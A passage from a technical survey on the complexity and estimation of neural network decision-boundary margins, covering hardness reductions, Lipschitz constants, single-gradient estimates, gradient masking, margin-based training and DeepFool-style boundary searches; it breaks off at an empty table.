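where a_R·x + b_R is the score in region R. With several classes, one repeats this for each rival. A region is the set of solutions to a list of linear inequalities, so finding each distance is a linear program in the 1-norm or the max-norm and a convex quadratic program in the 2-norm. Computers solve both quickly. One can even write the Euclidean distance out in full with arithmetic and a square root, because the nearest point is the foot of a perpendicular to some face, edge or corner of the piece. Nothing like the quintic of the cubing network arises.

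### How many regions there are

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) list the regions layer by layer in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line or plane in higher dimensions. These hyperplanes cut the input space into cells. The first layer's outputs are linear inside each cell, so each unit of the second layer also switches along a hyperplane there, which cuts the cell into smaller ones. The algorithm discards cells with no interior, records the linear function on each of the others, and moves on to the next layer.

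In d dimensions, n hyperplanes make at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. For two lines in the plane this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the example. For fixed d the sum grows like nᵈ, and each further hidden layer can multiply the number of regions by the same factor. A network with ℓ layers, including the output layer, has ℓ − 1 hidden layers and so at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions.

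A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units has at most 500,501 regions, and a computer can go through them all. With ten inputs, the limit is about 3 × 10²³. When there are at least as many inputs as units, every combination of active and inactive units can occur, so a network with 784 input pixels and one hidden layer of 100 units can have 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰.

Depth alone can also produce a huge number of regions, even with a single input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) uses the tent function, ReLU(2x) − 2 ReLU(2x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it n times gives a sawtooth with 2ⁿ straight pieces. Twenty applications give 1,048,576 pieces, and if the score is the sawtooth minus 1/2, each piece contains a boundary point.

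The margin at x = 0 is still easy to find. The first piece has slope 2²⁰, so the sawtooth first reaches 1/2 at x = 2⁻²¹, and the other million boundary points are farther away. Having many regions makes listing them slow, but it doesn't rule out a faster way to find the margin.

### Deciding whether the margin is below a given number

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is the margin at most r?" is such a problem for ReLU networks, because a differently labelled point within distance r is such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard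 problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven.

The usual way to show that a problem is NP-hard is a reduction, a fast translation of a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, reduce from 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, it computes

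1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))),

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. The sum of these outputs equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies them all.

A network's inputs need not be 0 or 1, and setting every variable to 1/2 would satisfy every clause, so the proof must exclude intermediate values. The extra units that Katz and colleagues published for this purpose do not exclude all of them, but this is easy to fix. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so requiring it to be zero allows only x = 0 and x = 1.

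This shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input and output that satisfy a given list of linear constraints. The margin is a special case of that problem, and a special case can be easier. In the max-norm it is not, as a small change to the construction shows. Let yᵢ be the output for clause i, and take the score

s(x) = 1/4 − Σ(1 − yᵢ) − Σ min(xⱼ, 1 − xⱼ),

with one sum over the clauses and the other over the variables. At the input (1/2, …, 1/2) every yᵢ is 1 and the score is negative. The points within max-norm distance 1/2 of this input are exactly those with all coordinates between 0 and 1. A satisfying assignment is one of them and has a score of 1/4, so if one exists, the margin is below 1/2.

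If there is no satisfying assignment, the margin is above 1/2, because any point within distance 1/2 with a score of zero or more would yield one. The two sums at such a point would total at most 1/4. Rounding its coordinates to 0 or 1 would change the total of the three parts of any clause by at most 1/4, from at least 3/4 to at least 1/2. Every clause would then have a true part, so the rounded point would be a satisfying assignment.

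A program that computed max-norm margins in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, even if it worked only for networks with one hidden layer. A closed-form formula for the margin that could be evaluated in polynomial time would give us such a program, so no such formula exists unless P = NP.

Most researchers also believe that some "no" answers to an NP-complete problem have no short proof. If they are right, then for some networks and inputs, the margin is above r but there is no short proof, or certificate, of this.

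### Approximating the margin

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit on how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the margin in the 1-norm. The proof is by reduction from Set Cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element.

Their network has an input uⱼ for each of the d sets, and all inputs start at zero. It converts uⱼ into a number tⱼ that is negative when uⱼ is below 1/d, positive when uⱼ is above 1 − 1/d, and zero in between. For each element, the network takes the largest tⱼ among the sets that contain it, and the score is the smallest of these maxima. The score is positive only when every element belongs to a set whose input exceeds 1 − 1/d.

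Weng and colleagues count the label as changed only when the score is positive, so the smallest change that suffices is to raise the inputs of the sets in a smallest cover just past 1 − 1/d. If that cover has m sets, the margin is m(1 − 1/d). For the elements 1 to 4 and the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, the smallest cover has two sets, so the margin is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

Set Cover is hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the smallest cover, where n is the number of elements. By the reduction, the same limit applies to the 1-norm margin of a network with n hidden units. (Weng and colleagues count each "largest of several numbers" as one unit. Computing it with ReLUs takes more units, which lowers the constant in front of the logarithm but not the logarithmic growth.)

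The limit applies to both lower and upper bounds, because multiplying a lower bound by its guaranteed factor gives an upper bound with the same guarantee. If P ≠ NP, every fast method for certifying 1-norm margins must therefore underestimate the margin of some networks by a factor that grows with network size.

### Networks with few inputs

These reductions add an input for every variable or set. For a fixed number of inputs d and a fixed number of layers, listing the regions takes polynomial time, but d appears in the exponent. The next question is whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d, meaning that some algorithm solves it in g(d)·Nᶜ steps, where N is the length of the input, g can be any function and c does not depend on d. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, an algorithm that takes 2ᵈ·n steps needs about a million, while one that takes nᵈ steps needs 10³⁰.

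The counterpart of NP-hardness here is W[1]-hardness. If a W[1]-hard problem were fixed-parameter tractable, every problem in the class W[1] would be too, which researchers consider very unlikely. The standard example is finding k nodes in a graph that are all connected to one another. In a graph with n nodes, trying every group of k takes about nᵏ steps, and nobody knows how to remove k from the exponent of n.

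Froese and colleagues study whether a ReLU network's score is positive anywhere. An input with a negative score has a finite margin if the score is positive somewhere and an infinite margin if it is negative everywhere. Any algorithm that computes the margin exactly or within some factor, in any norm, must therefore distinguish these two cases.

They reduce from a version of the graph problem in which each node has one of k colours and the k connected nodes must all have different colours. The network has only k inputs, one for each colour, and the value of an input selects a node of that colour. The nodes have whole numbers as labels, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum (1, 2, 4, 8 and 13, for example). The hidden units produce two kinds of narrow spikes, all of height 1:

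- For each colour, the output has a spike wherever that colour's input is close to the number of one of its nodes.
- For each pair of colours, it has a spike wherever the sum of the two inputs is close to the sum for a pair of connected nodes. If an edge joins nodes 2 and 4, there is a spike at 6.

With three colours, the spikes can add up to 6 only if the graph has three connected nodes of different colours. Otherwise the total never exceeds 5, so subtracting 5 gives a score that is positive for some input exactly when three such nodes exist. The network needs one hidden layer, with three units for every node and every edge.

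Deciding whether the score is ever positive is therefore W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. A stronger result holds if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This is the conjecture that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Under it, the exponent of N must grow at least in proportion to d for networks with a fixed number of layers. Listing the regions is then essentially the best possible method, though Froese and colleagues leave open whether the exponent can be reduced by a constant factor, for example from d to d/2.

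The problem is NP-hard even with one input (d = 1) when the number of layers is unlimited, because a single number can encode k choices as its digits and the early layers can extract the digits one at a time. By choosing similar values for d and ℓ, Froese and colleagues also rule out running times such as N^(ℓ+d), again assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Depth and input dimension multiply in the exponent, as they do in the number of regions.

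### The Lipschitz constant

Many lower bounds on the margin use the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in the score to the change in the input that causes it. For a ReLU network, this constant equals the largest dual norm of the gradient over all regions. The gradients in the two-unit example are (0,0), (−1,0), (0,−1) and (−1,−1), so the network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant is √2. Listing the regions gives the constant for any ReLU network, and takes as much computation as finding the margin that way.

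Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues extended this to every p-norm and showed that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, by reducing from the same colour problem. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any factor is hard. Passing the spike network's score through one more ReLU shows why. The result is zero everywhere if the score is never positive, so its Lipschitz constant is zero exactly in that case.

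That argument depends on distinguishing zero from a positive number. Li, Liu and You avoid this by reducing from the problem of satisfying as many two-part clauses as possible. They match the 2ⁿ pieces of the sawtooth to the 2ⁿ truth assignments of n variables, and prove that approximating the constant of a deep network within a factor below 22/21 is NP-hard, even when the network has a single input.

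Input-convex networks looked like a possible exception. In these networks all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, so the output is a convex function, and finding its minimum is easy. The earlier hardness proofs needed positive and negative output weights to cancel each other. The simplest input-convex network has one hidden layer and computes

F(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x).

Its gradient in any region is the sum of the vectors aᵢ of the active units, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of any such sum. For the vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,1), the longest sum in the Euclidean norm is (0,1) + (−1,1) = (−1,2), so the constant is √5.

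Finding the longest sum is hard in general. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that deciding whether the Euclidean constant reaches a given value is NP-complete and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. They reduce from the problem of finding a copy of a small graph inside a larger one. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, reduce from the colour problem and prove W[1]-hardness for every p-norm with rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. They mention three other independent proofs from about the same time, including Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana's and one by an AI pipeline.

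These results also apply to margins. Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies F(x) by the same number, so F increases at a constant rate in each direction from the origin, and the highest of these rates is the Lipschitz constant L. The margin at the origin for the score F(x) − 1 is therefore exactly 1/L. In the example, it is 1/√5 ≈ 0.447, and the nearest boundary point is (−0.2, 0.4). Computing the Euclidean margin of a single input is thus NP-hard even for networks this simple.

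How hard the margin is to compute depends on the norm and the input. Under the 1-norm, only the largest coordinate of the gradient matters, so L can be found by summing the positive and negative entries of the vectors separately in each coordinate and taking the largest total in absolute value. In the example, this gives L = 2 and a margin of 0.5 at the origin. For inputs with a positive score, the margin is easy to compute in all three norms used here, because the points with F(x) ≤ 1 form a convex set and finding the nearest point in it is a convex optimization problem. The same network can therefore have margins that are easy to compute for one label and hard for the other.

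### Whether trained networks are hard

All of these results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness means that every fast algorithm fails on some networks, but not that any particular network is hard. The networks in the proofs encode a puzzle, and training on photographs may never produce networks like them. The results also rest on unproved assumptions, unlike the algebraic proof for the cubing network. The strongest assumption is the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It implies that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, which in turn implies P ≠ NP.

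The problem remains hard under some natural restrictions. It is still hard for the spike network of Froese and colleagues, which has one hidden layer, weights of moderate size and only a few connections per unit. They conclude that only very specific assumptions would ensure that the regions are few and easy to list, and that it is unclear whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

Katz and colleagues found some evidence that trained networks can be easier than the worst case. They tested aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. When necessary, their solver splits a problem into two cases, one with a given unit active and one with it inactive, but it never made close to 300 such splits in a row. The difficulty still varied greatly between inputs to the same network. Proving that no change of up to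 0.1 in the max-norm altered the label took 863 seconds for one input and 14,560 seconds for another.

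## Estimates computed from a single gradient

The linear formula needs only a score and a weight vector, so it takes almost no time to evaluate. The fastest way to estimate a deep network's margin is to apply this formula as if the network were linear, using the network's score at the input and the gradient of that score in place of the weight vector.

### Derivation

For a small change z to an input x, a smooth score is approximately

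f(x + z) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·z.

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of f. The right side is a linear score in z, with the gradient in place of the weight vector w. The smallest z that brings it to zero therefore has the size that the linear formula gives:

estimate = |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1 when the p-norm measures distance.

With several classes, one computes an estimate from the logit gap to each rival class and takes the smallest of these estimates, as with linear scores. Standard software obtains a gradient by backpropagation, which takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

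### Errors in both directions

In the ellipse example, the score at (1,0) is −3/4 and the gradient is (1/2, 0), so the estimate is 1.5, while the true margin is 0.816. In the cubic example, the score at (1,0) is 1 and the gradient is (3, −1), so the estimate is 1/√10, or about 0.316, while the true margin is 0.445. The estimate is also too large for the ellipse and too small for the cubic in the other norms.

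| Distance measured in | Ellipse: estimate | Ellipse: margin | Cubic: estimate | Cubic: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 1.5 | 0.816 | 0.316 | 0.445 |
| max-norm | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.318 |
| 1-norm | 1.5 | 0.866 | 0.333 | 0.615 |

Whether the estimate is too large or too small depends on how the score curves. On the ellipse network, the score rises towards zero increasingly fast as x grows, so the boundary is closer than the estimate based on the slope at the input. The gradient also points at (2,0), which is not the nearest boundary point. On the cubic network, the score falls increasingly slowly as x decreases from 1, so the boundary is farther away than the estimate.

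The lead of the predicted class is |f| where the label is unchanged and −|f| where it has changed. If the lead is convex on the ball around the input whose radius is the estimate, it lies on or above its linear approximation there, so the estimate cannot exceed the margin. If the lead is concave on that ball, the estimate cannot fall below the margin. The lead is concave for the ellipse and convex for the cubic at positive x. A deep network's lead is usually neither convex nor concave.

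The estimate is infinite where the gradient is zero. This happens at the centre of the ellipse, (0,0), where the margin is 1. At (0.01, 0), the margin is almost exactly 1, but the estimate is 200.

The estimate is exact if f is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, on the whole ball whose radius is the estimate, because the proof for linear classifiers then applies inside the ball. With several classes, the gap to every rival class must be affine on the ball whose radius is the smallest estimate.

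The estimate can be wrong even when f is affine on the straight path to the predicted boundary point. This happens for the two-unit ReLU network at (−0.1, 0.4), where the nearest piece of boundary is in a neighbouring region. The estimate can still be right when the ball reaches into other regions, as it is for the same network at (0.2, 0.2).

### Dependence on how the score is written

Many different scores produce the same labels. Cubing a score preserves its sign, so f³ has the same decision boundary and the same margins as f. Its gradient, however, is 3f²∇f, and the estimate becomes

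|f|³ / (3f²‖∇f‖) = |f| / (3‖∇f‖),

one third of its former value. For the ellipse this turns 1.5 into 0.5, so an overestimate becomes an underestimate although no decision has changed. The cube root of f would give 4.5.

Yueksel (2026), in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, proves that replacing f by ψ(f), where ψ is any increasing function with ψ(0) = 0, changes the estimate to |ψ(f)| / (ψ′(f)‖∇f‖). Only multiplication by a positive constant leaves the estimate the same at every score.

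Yueksel studies advice for people whom a classifier has rejected, for example for a loan. The simplest advice is to move along the gradient by the distance that the one-gradient estimate gives, and it succeeds if the classifier then accepts the person. On each of three data sets, Yueksel could set the success rate anywhere between 0% and 100% by choosing among rescalings that didn't change any of the classifier's decisions.

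Probabilities are a common rescaling. With two classes, the sigmoid σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) converts the logit gap into the probability of one class, and the boundary is where this equals 1/2. Using σ(f) − 1/2 as the score replaces |f| in the estimate by

|σ(f) − 1/2| / (σ(f)(1 − σ(f))) = sinh|f|.

Using probabilities instead of logits raises the estimate by 18% at a logit gap of 1. At a gap of 10, sinh|f| is about 11,013, so the estimate is about 1,100 times larger. An estimate of 0.5 from the logits would become about 550. Estimates from logits avoid this inflation, but the logits are just one of many possible scores for the same classifier, and they are not guaranteed to be close to linear.

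### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network has small or misleading gradients at inputs close to its decision boundary. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applies the term to defences whose gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. It attributes the problem to operations without a meaningful derivative, randomness in the network, or long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode.

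Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, describes a network that first rounds each input coordinate up to the next multiple of 1/255. The score is then constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the one-gradient estimate there is infinite. The rounding changes each coordinate by at most 1/255, so a fragile classifier remains about as fragile as before. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes the function continuous, but the gradient at a randomly chosen input is still almost always zero.

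Masking can also change the gradient's direction. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) contrasts a robust network, whose boundary is farther from the data, with a masked one, whose gradient only points in a different direction. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000y) to the ellipse score changes the score by at most 0.001 and the margin at (1,0) by less than 0.001. But the gradient there becomes (1/2, 1), which points 63 degrees away from its former direction, and the estimate drops from 1.5 to 0.67. Flat stretches of the score make the estimate too high, but small ripples like this one can make it too low.

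Masking can occur without a deliberate defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of exactly zero in image classifiers trained on voting data. The networks' output probabilities were so close to 1 and 0 that the limited precision of computer arithmetic rounded them to exactly those values. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any number above about 17 rounds to 1, so its computed derivative, σ(1 − σ), is zero. An attack using a modified loss overcame the problem.

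Burfitt and colleagues encountered vanishing gradients when they tried to measure decision boundaries from points that were not close to the training data. Far from the boundary, the network's output was nearly constant, which made the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) much less effective at finding the boundary. FGSM is a standard one-step attack that changes every input coordinate by the same amount, with signs taken from the gradient of the loss.

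### Training networks to increase the estimate

The estimate is an explicit formula, so a training procedure can try to increase it. Ruitong Huang and colleagues had derived the formula by 2015, and Alexander Matyasko and Lap-Pui Chau applied a similar one to robustness in 2017. Elsayed and colleagues, who credit both groups, built it into a loss for large image classifiers. This loss can enforce a margin at any layer.

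For a training input with true label y, their loss for each other class i is

max{0, γ + (fᵢ − f_y) / (ε + ‖∇fᵢ − ∇f_y‖_q)},

where γ is the desired margin and ε = 10⁻⁶ prevents division by zero. For a correctly classified input, the fraction is minus the estimated distance to the boundary with class i. The loss is then the amount by which this distance falls short of γ, or zero if it doesn't. For a misclassified input, the fraction is positive, and the loss is γ plus the distance to the correct side. The total loss takes the sum or the maximum over the other classes.

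The hidden-layer version takes the gradient with respect to the activations of an intermediate layer instead of the input. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses the same estimate to predict test error and normalizes the hidden-layer distances to offset the effect of rescaling.

Training adjusts the weights using the derivative of the loss, and this loss already contains a gradient. Differentiating it in full would require second derivatives, which take much more memory. Elsayed and colleagues therefore recompute the denominator, which contains the gradient, at each step but treat it as a constant when they update the weights. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, this shortcut made little difference to accuracy. However, each update raises the logit gap without accounting for how the gradient changes, although the estimate depends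 on both.

The desired margin, γ, is also not a literal distance. For CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs, γ was between 5,000 and 20,000 at every layer. Even with pixel values from 0 to 255, no two images are that far apart in the max-norm. With that norm, the margin at the input cannot reach γ, so the input term effectively puts constant upward pressure on the estimate.

Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy, the usual loss. To limit the cost on ImageNet, a data set with many classes, the loss compared the true class with only one other. On clean data with correct labels, accuracy was about the same as with cross-entropy: 99.4% on MNIST for both losses and 78% on ImageNet for both. The gains came under harder conditions:

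| Test | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80% of training labels wrong | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| MNIST, adversarial examples made on another network | 67% | 90% |
| ImageNet, FGSM applied to the network itself | 33% | 44% |

With only 68 MNIST training images, a network trained with the max-norm version of the loss was about 3.7 percentage points more accurate than one trained with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, the gain was 4 to 10 points for two of the three norms. Applying the loss at all the chosen layers worked better than applying it only at the input, even against adversarial examples, which are made by changing the input.

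Elsayed and colleagues measured robustness with FGSM and a version that repeats it in small steps. Both attacks use the gradient of the loss, so masking could explain some of the gain in robustness when the attacks used the network's own gradients. Masking is less likely to explain the gain against examples made on another network, although such examples are a weaker test.

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (*Does simple trump complex?*, 2025) retested the loss on CIFAR-10 with two stronger attacks, each allowed to change the input by up to 8/255 in the max-norm. This was not an exact replication, because they used a smaller network, applied the loss only to the input and compared the true class with only one other class. APGD-CE takes many steps along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack combines APGD-CE with three more attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

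| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under APGD-CE | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Margin loss after a period of ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| The same, with an exponential penalty on small margins | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Margin loss with distances found by a search | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
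| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The fourth network in the table classified almost half of the images correctly under APGD-CE, but AutoAttack fooled it on nearly all of them. A gap this large suggests gradient masking. Raising the estimate made APGD-CE fail on many images without moving the decision boundary more than 8/255 away from them.

Replacing the one-gradient estimate with a more accurate distance, found by searching for the nearest boundary point, lowered the accuracy under APGD-CE. Only DyART was robust to AutoAttack. It also searches for boundary points, but it computes how the margin changes with the weights, whereas the margin loss only approximates this change. Brooks and colleagues suspect that this computation explains DyART's robustness.

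### Measured errors in trained networks

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) compared the estimate with distances to boundary points found by numerical optimization. The network had 12 hidden layers with a smooth activation and classified CIFAR-10 images as ships or planes from 200 numbers summarizing each image. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for images farther away.

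The direction of the gradient was much more useful than the estimated distance. Following that direction until the label changed gave a distance that averaged 1.06 times the optimized one. The score must therefore have fallen steeply near the image and more slowly farther out. In 7% of cases, however, the path left the set of valid images before reaching the boundary.

The gradient often pointed well away from the nearest boundary point that the optimization found, especially for images far from the boundary. Such a direction can still lead to a boundary point that is almost as near. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that CIFAR-10 networks have many perpendicular directions in which the boundary is only slightly farther away than its nearest point.

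Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) wrote in *The Missing Margin*, citing Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, that the single-gradient approximation probably underestimates the distance to the decision boundary considerably. They used constrained optimization instead, which required solving 8.9 million separate problems for their MNIST networks alone.

Mouton later found that the estimate is not always too low. The comparison used two groups of ten networks from a public competition, with 500 training inputs per network. The reference distances came from a modified version of DeepFool, which repeats the linear approximation until it reaches the boundary. In one group, the average estimate was too high for all ten networks. In the other, it was close to the DeepFool distance, sometimes slightly above and sometimes slightly below. In both groups, the estimate was accurate for inputs with very small margins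 and became less reliable as the margin grew.

Evidence that a single-gradient estimate is too large is more reliable than evidence that it is too small. DeepFool and numerical optimization both find actual boundary points, so their distances are upper bounds on the margin, up to a small numerical tolerance. An estimate above such a distance is certainly too large, but one below it might also be too large if the search missed a nearer boundary point. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary reduced this risk by running several optimization programs, which nearly always agreed.

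Training also affects the error. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the boundary near CIFAR-10 test images. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Training on adversarial examples made the boundary flatter, which reduces one source of error. But a flat boundary alone does not make the estimate accurate. The score (w·x + b)³ has a perfectly flat boundary, yet its estimate is always a third of the margin.

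### Corrections with a little more information

Yueksel studies what one additional measurement can add. The aim is to find the first boundary crossing on the straight path along the gradient, which is at least as far away as the nearest boundary point. Let d be the one-gradient estimate in the 2-norm, a the length of the gradient, and κ the second derivative of the score along the path, with the sign chosen so that a positive κ means the score approaches zero at an increasing rate. Treating the score as quadratic along the path gives the corrected distance

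2d / (1 + √(1 + 2κd/a)).

Computing κ takes one Hessian-vector product, which gives the rate at which the gradient changes in a chosen direction without computing all the second derivatives. Another method is to evaluate the score at distance d along the path and fit the quadratic to that value. Only the second method is useful for ReLU networks, because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

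| Example | One gradient | With curvature at the input | With one more score | First crossing on the path | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.816 |
| Cubic | 0.316 | 0.632 | 0.542 | 0.489 | 0.445 |

On the ellipse, the score is exactly quadratic, so both corrections give the crossing at (2,0). Neither gives the margin, because the nearest boundary points are not on this path. On the cubic, κ is −5.4 and the number under the square root is negative, so the fitted quadratic turns back before it reaches zero. In this case Yueksel's rule returns 2d, which is too far. Using the additional score gives a better result, but it also overshoots.

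Yueksel tested the methods on 80 small networks with smooth activations, trained on three data sets about people and one of clothing images. The plain step of length d reached the boundary for 76.6% of the rejected inputs overall, but the rate varied widely between data sets. In a related comparison of networks trained without any special penalty, the step reached the boundary for every rejected input on a credit data set and for only 0.3% on a census data set.

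The curvature correction reduced the average overshoot from 0.041 to 0.005, but only 28.9% of its steps reached the boundary. Yueksel therefore added a safety allowance based on the errors on a separate set of inputs. With this allowance and one additional score, 96.0% of the steps reached the boundary, and the average overshoot was 0.0016. The statistical guarantee limits how often such steps fall short across a population, but it does not ensure that the step for any particular input reaches the boundary.

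For 94.7% of the inputs to the small networks, the sign of κ correctly predicted whether the plain step would succeed. The evidence for deep networks is weaker. On a deeper network for photographs of faces, the share of inputs with a favourable κ differed from the share of successful steps by 35.2 percentage points.

### Why the estimate is not a bound

No formula that uses only the score and gradient at the input can give the margin in general. The single-input classifiers 0.2x² + x − 1 and −0.2x² + x − 1 both have score −1 and slope 1 at x = 0, so the estimate is 1 for both, but their margins are 0.854 and 1.382. Yueksel proves that, for any limit on the curvature that is small enough relative to the slope, every formula of this kind falls short of the boundary for some scores or overshoots it for others. With no limit on the curvature, a score of −1 and a slope of 1 are compatible with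 any positive margin.

Estimates computed from a single gradient omit the error of the linear approximation. *Neural Expansion* (2026) includes this error in a lower bound on the distance to the boundary along a given direction. The bound's numerator is the logit gap minus δ, where δ is an upper bound on the approximation error at the boundary point. Finding a valid δ therefore requires information about the network away from the input.

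Yueksel bounds the error in a similar way. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L and its length is at least γ in a suitable region around the input, then under a further technical condition the estimate d differs from the margin by at most Ld²/(2γ). For the cubic example, on a ball of radius 0.5, L is 9 and γ is 1.25, so the bound on the error is 0.36. This is larger than the estimate, 0.316, so it gives no positive lower bound on the margin. Proving lower bounds requires tighter limits on how the network changes around the input.

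The estimate alone does not give an upper bound on the margin either, but one more evaluation sometimes does. On the ellipse, a step of 1.5 along the gradient leads to (2.5, 0), where the score is 0.5625. The label has changed, so the margin is at most 1.5. On the cubic, the step leads to (0.7, 0.1), where the score has fallen from 1 to 0.243 but the label is the same, so this step gives no bound on the margin. The new point is closer to the boundary, though, and one can compute the gradient there and take another step.

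## Searches that follow gradients to the decision boundary

A single gradient step may stop short of the decision boundary or land far beyond it. A search evaluates the network again after each step and continues until it finds a point that the network labels differently from the original input. The distance from the input to that point is an upper bound on the margin.

### Repeated linearization

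DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeats the one-gradient step. With two classes, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score f and its gradient ∇f at the current point, beginning with the input.
2. Treat the score as linear and move by −f∇f/‖∇f‖², the smallest change that would bring it to zero.
3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, return to step 1 from the new point.

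The result is the straight-line distance from the input to the last point, not the sum of the step lengths. On the cubic example, the first three steps are:

| Steps taken | Point | Score | Distance from (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.100) | 0.243 | 0.316 |
| 2 | (0.587, 0.177) | 0.025 | 0.449 |
| 3 | (0.574, 0.189) | 0.0003 | 0.466 |

The score is convex on this stretch, so it lies above each linear approximation and every step ends just short of the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues often saw DeepFool approach a boundary without crossing it, so they lengthen the total change by 2%. In this example, the longer change ends at (0.566, 0.193), where the score is −0.012. This point is across the boundary, so the margin is at most 0.475. Its true value is 0.445.

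On the ellipse, DeepFool stops after one step because the label has changed at (2.5, 0). It gives an upper bound of 1.5 (1.53 with the extra 2%), well above the margin of 0.816.

With several classes, each step computes the one-gradient estimate for every rival class and moves towards the boundary that appears closest, which can change from one step to the next. For other norms, the step uses the dual norm of the gradient, as in the linear formula. The method usually needs few steps. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) reports one to three on small data sets and three to six on ImageNet.

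Repeating the step corrects for a badly scaled score. For (w·x + b)³, the first step covers only a third of the margin, but each further step covers a third of the remaining distance, so less than 2% remains after ten steps. Repetition does less to correct the direction. Each step is the shortest way to the boundary from the current point, and nothing in the rule keeps the search close to the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the method greedy and say it may not converge to the smallest change, though they believe its results are good approximations.

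In the paper's experiments, DeepFool found closer points than earlier methods. On one CIFAR-10 network, its average change was 2.3% of the length of the image vector and took 1.1 seconds to compute. A slower optimization method found changes of 2.4% in more than 50 seconds, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needed 12%. The comparison with FGSM was somewhat unfair, because FGSM changes every pixel equally, which is inefficient in the 2-norm. But all three methods give upper bounds on the margin, and a smaller upper bound is closer to it, so DeepFool was the most accurate of the three on this network.

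### Searching along the initial gradient

Another approach follows a straight line in the direction of the first gradient and looks for the point where it crosses the boundary. This reduces a search over thousands of input variables to a search for one unknown, the distance t along the line. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) finds t by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval whose ends have different labels.

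The line may cross the boundary several times, and the first crossing gives the best bound. Brau and colleagues begin with a point far along the line and try half its distance, a quarter, an eighth and so on. They start the bisection from the shortest of these distances at which the label still differs from the original. This makes finding the first crossing more likely but does not guarantee it. They also tried Newton's method, which can jump to a later crossing.

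| Method | Ellipse | Cubic |
|---|---|---|
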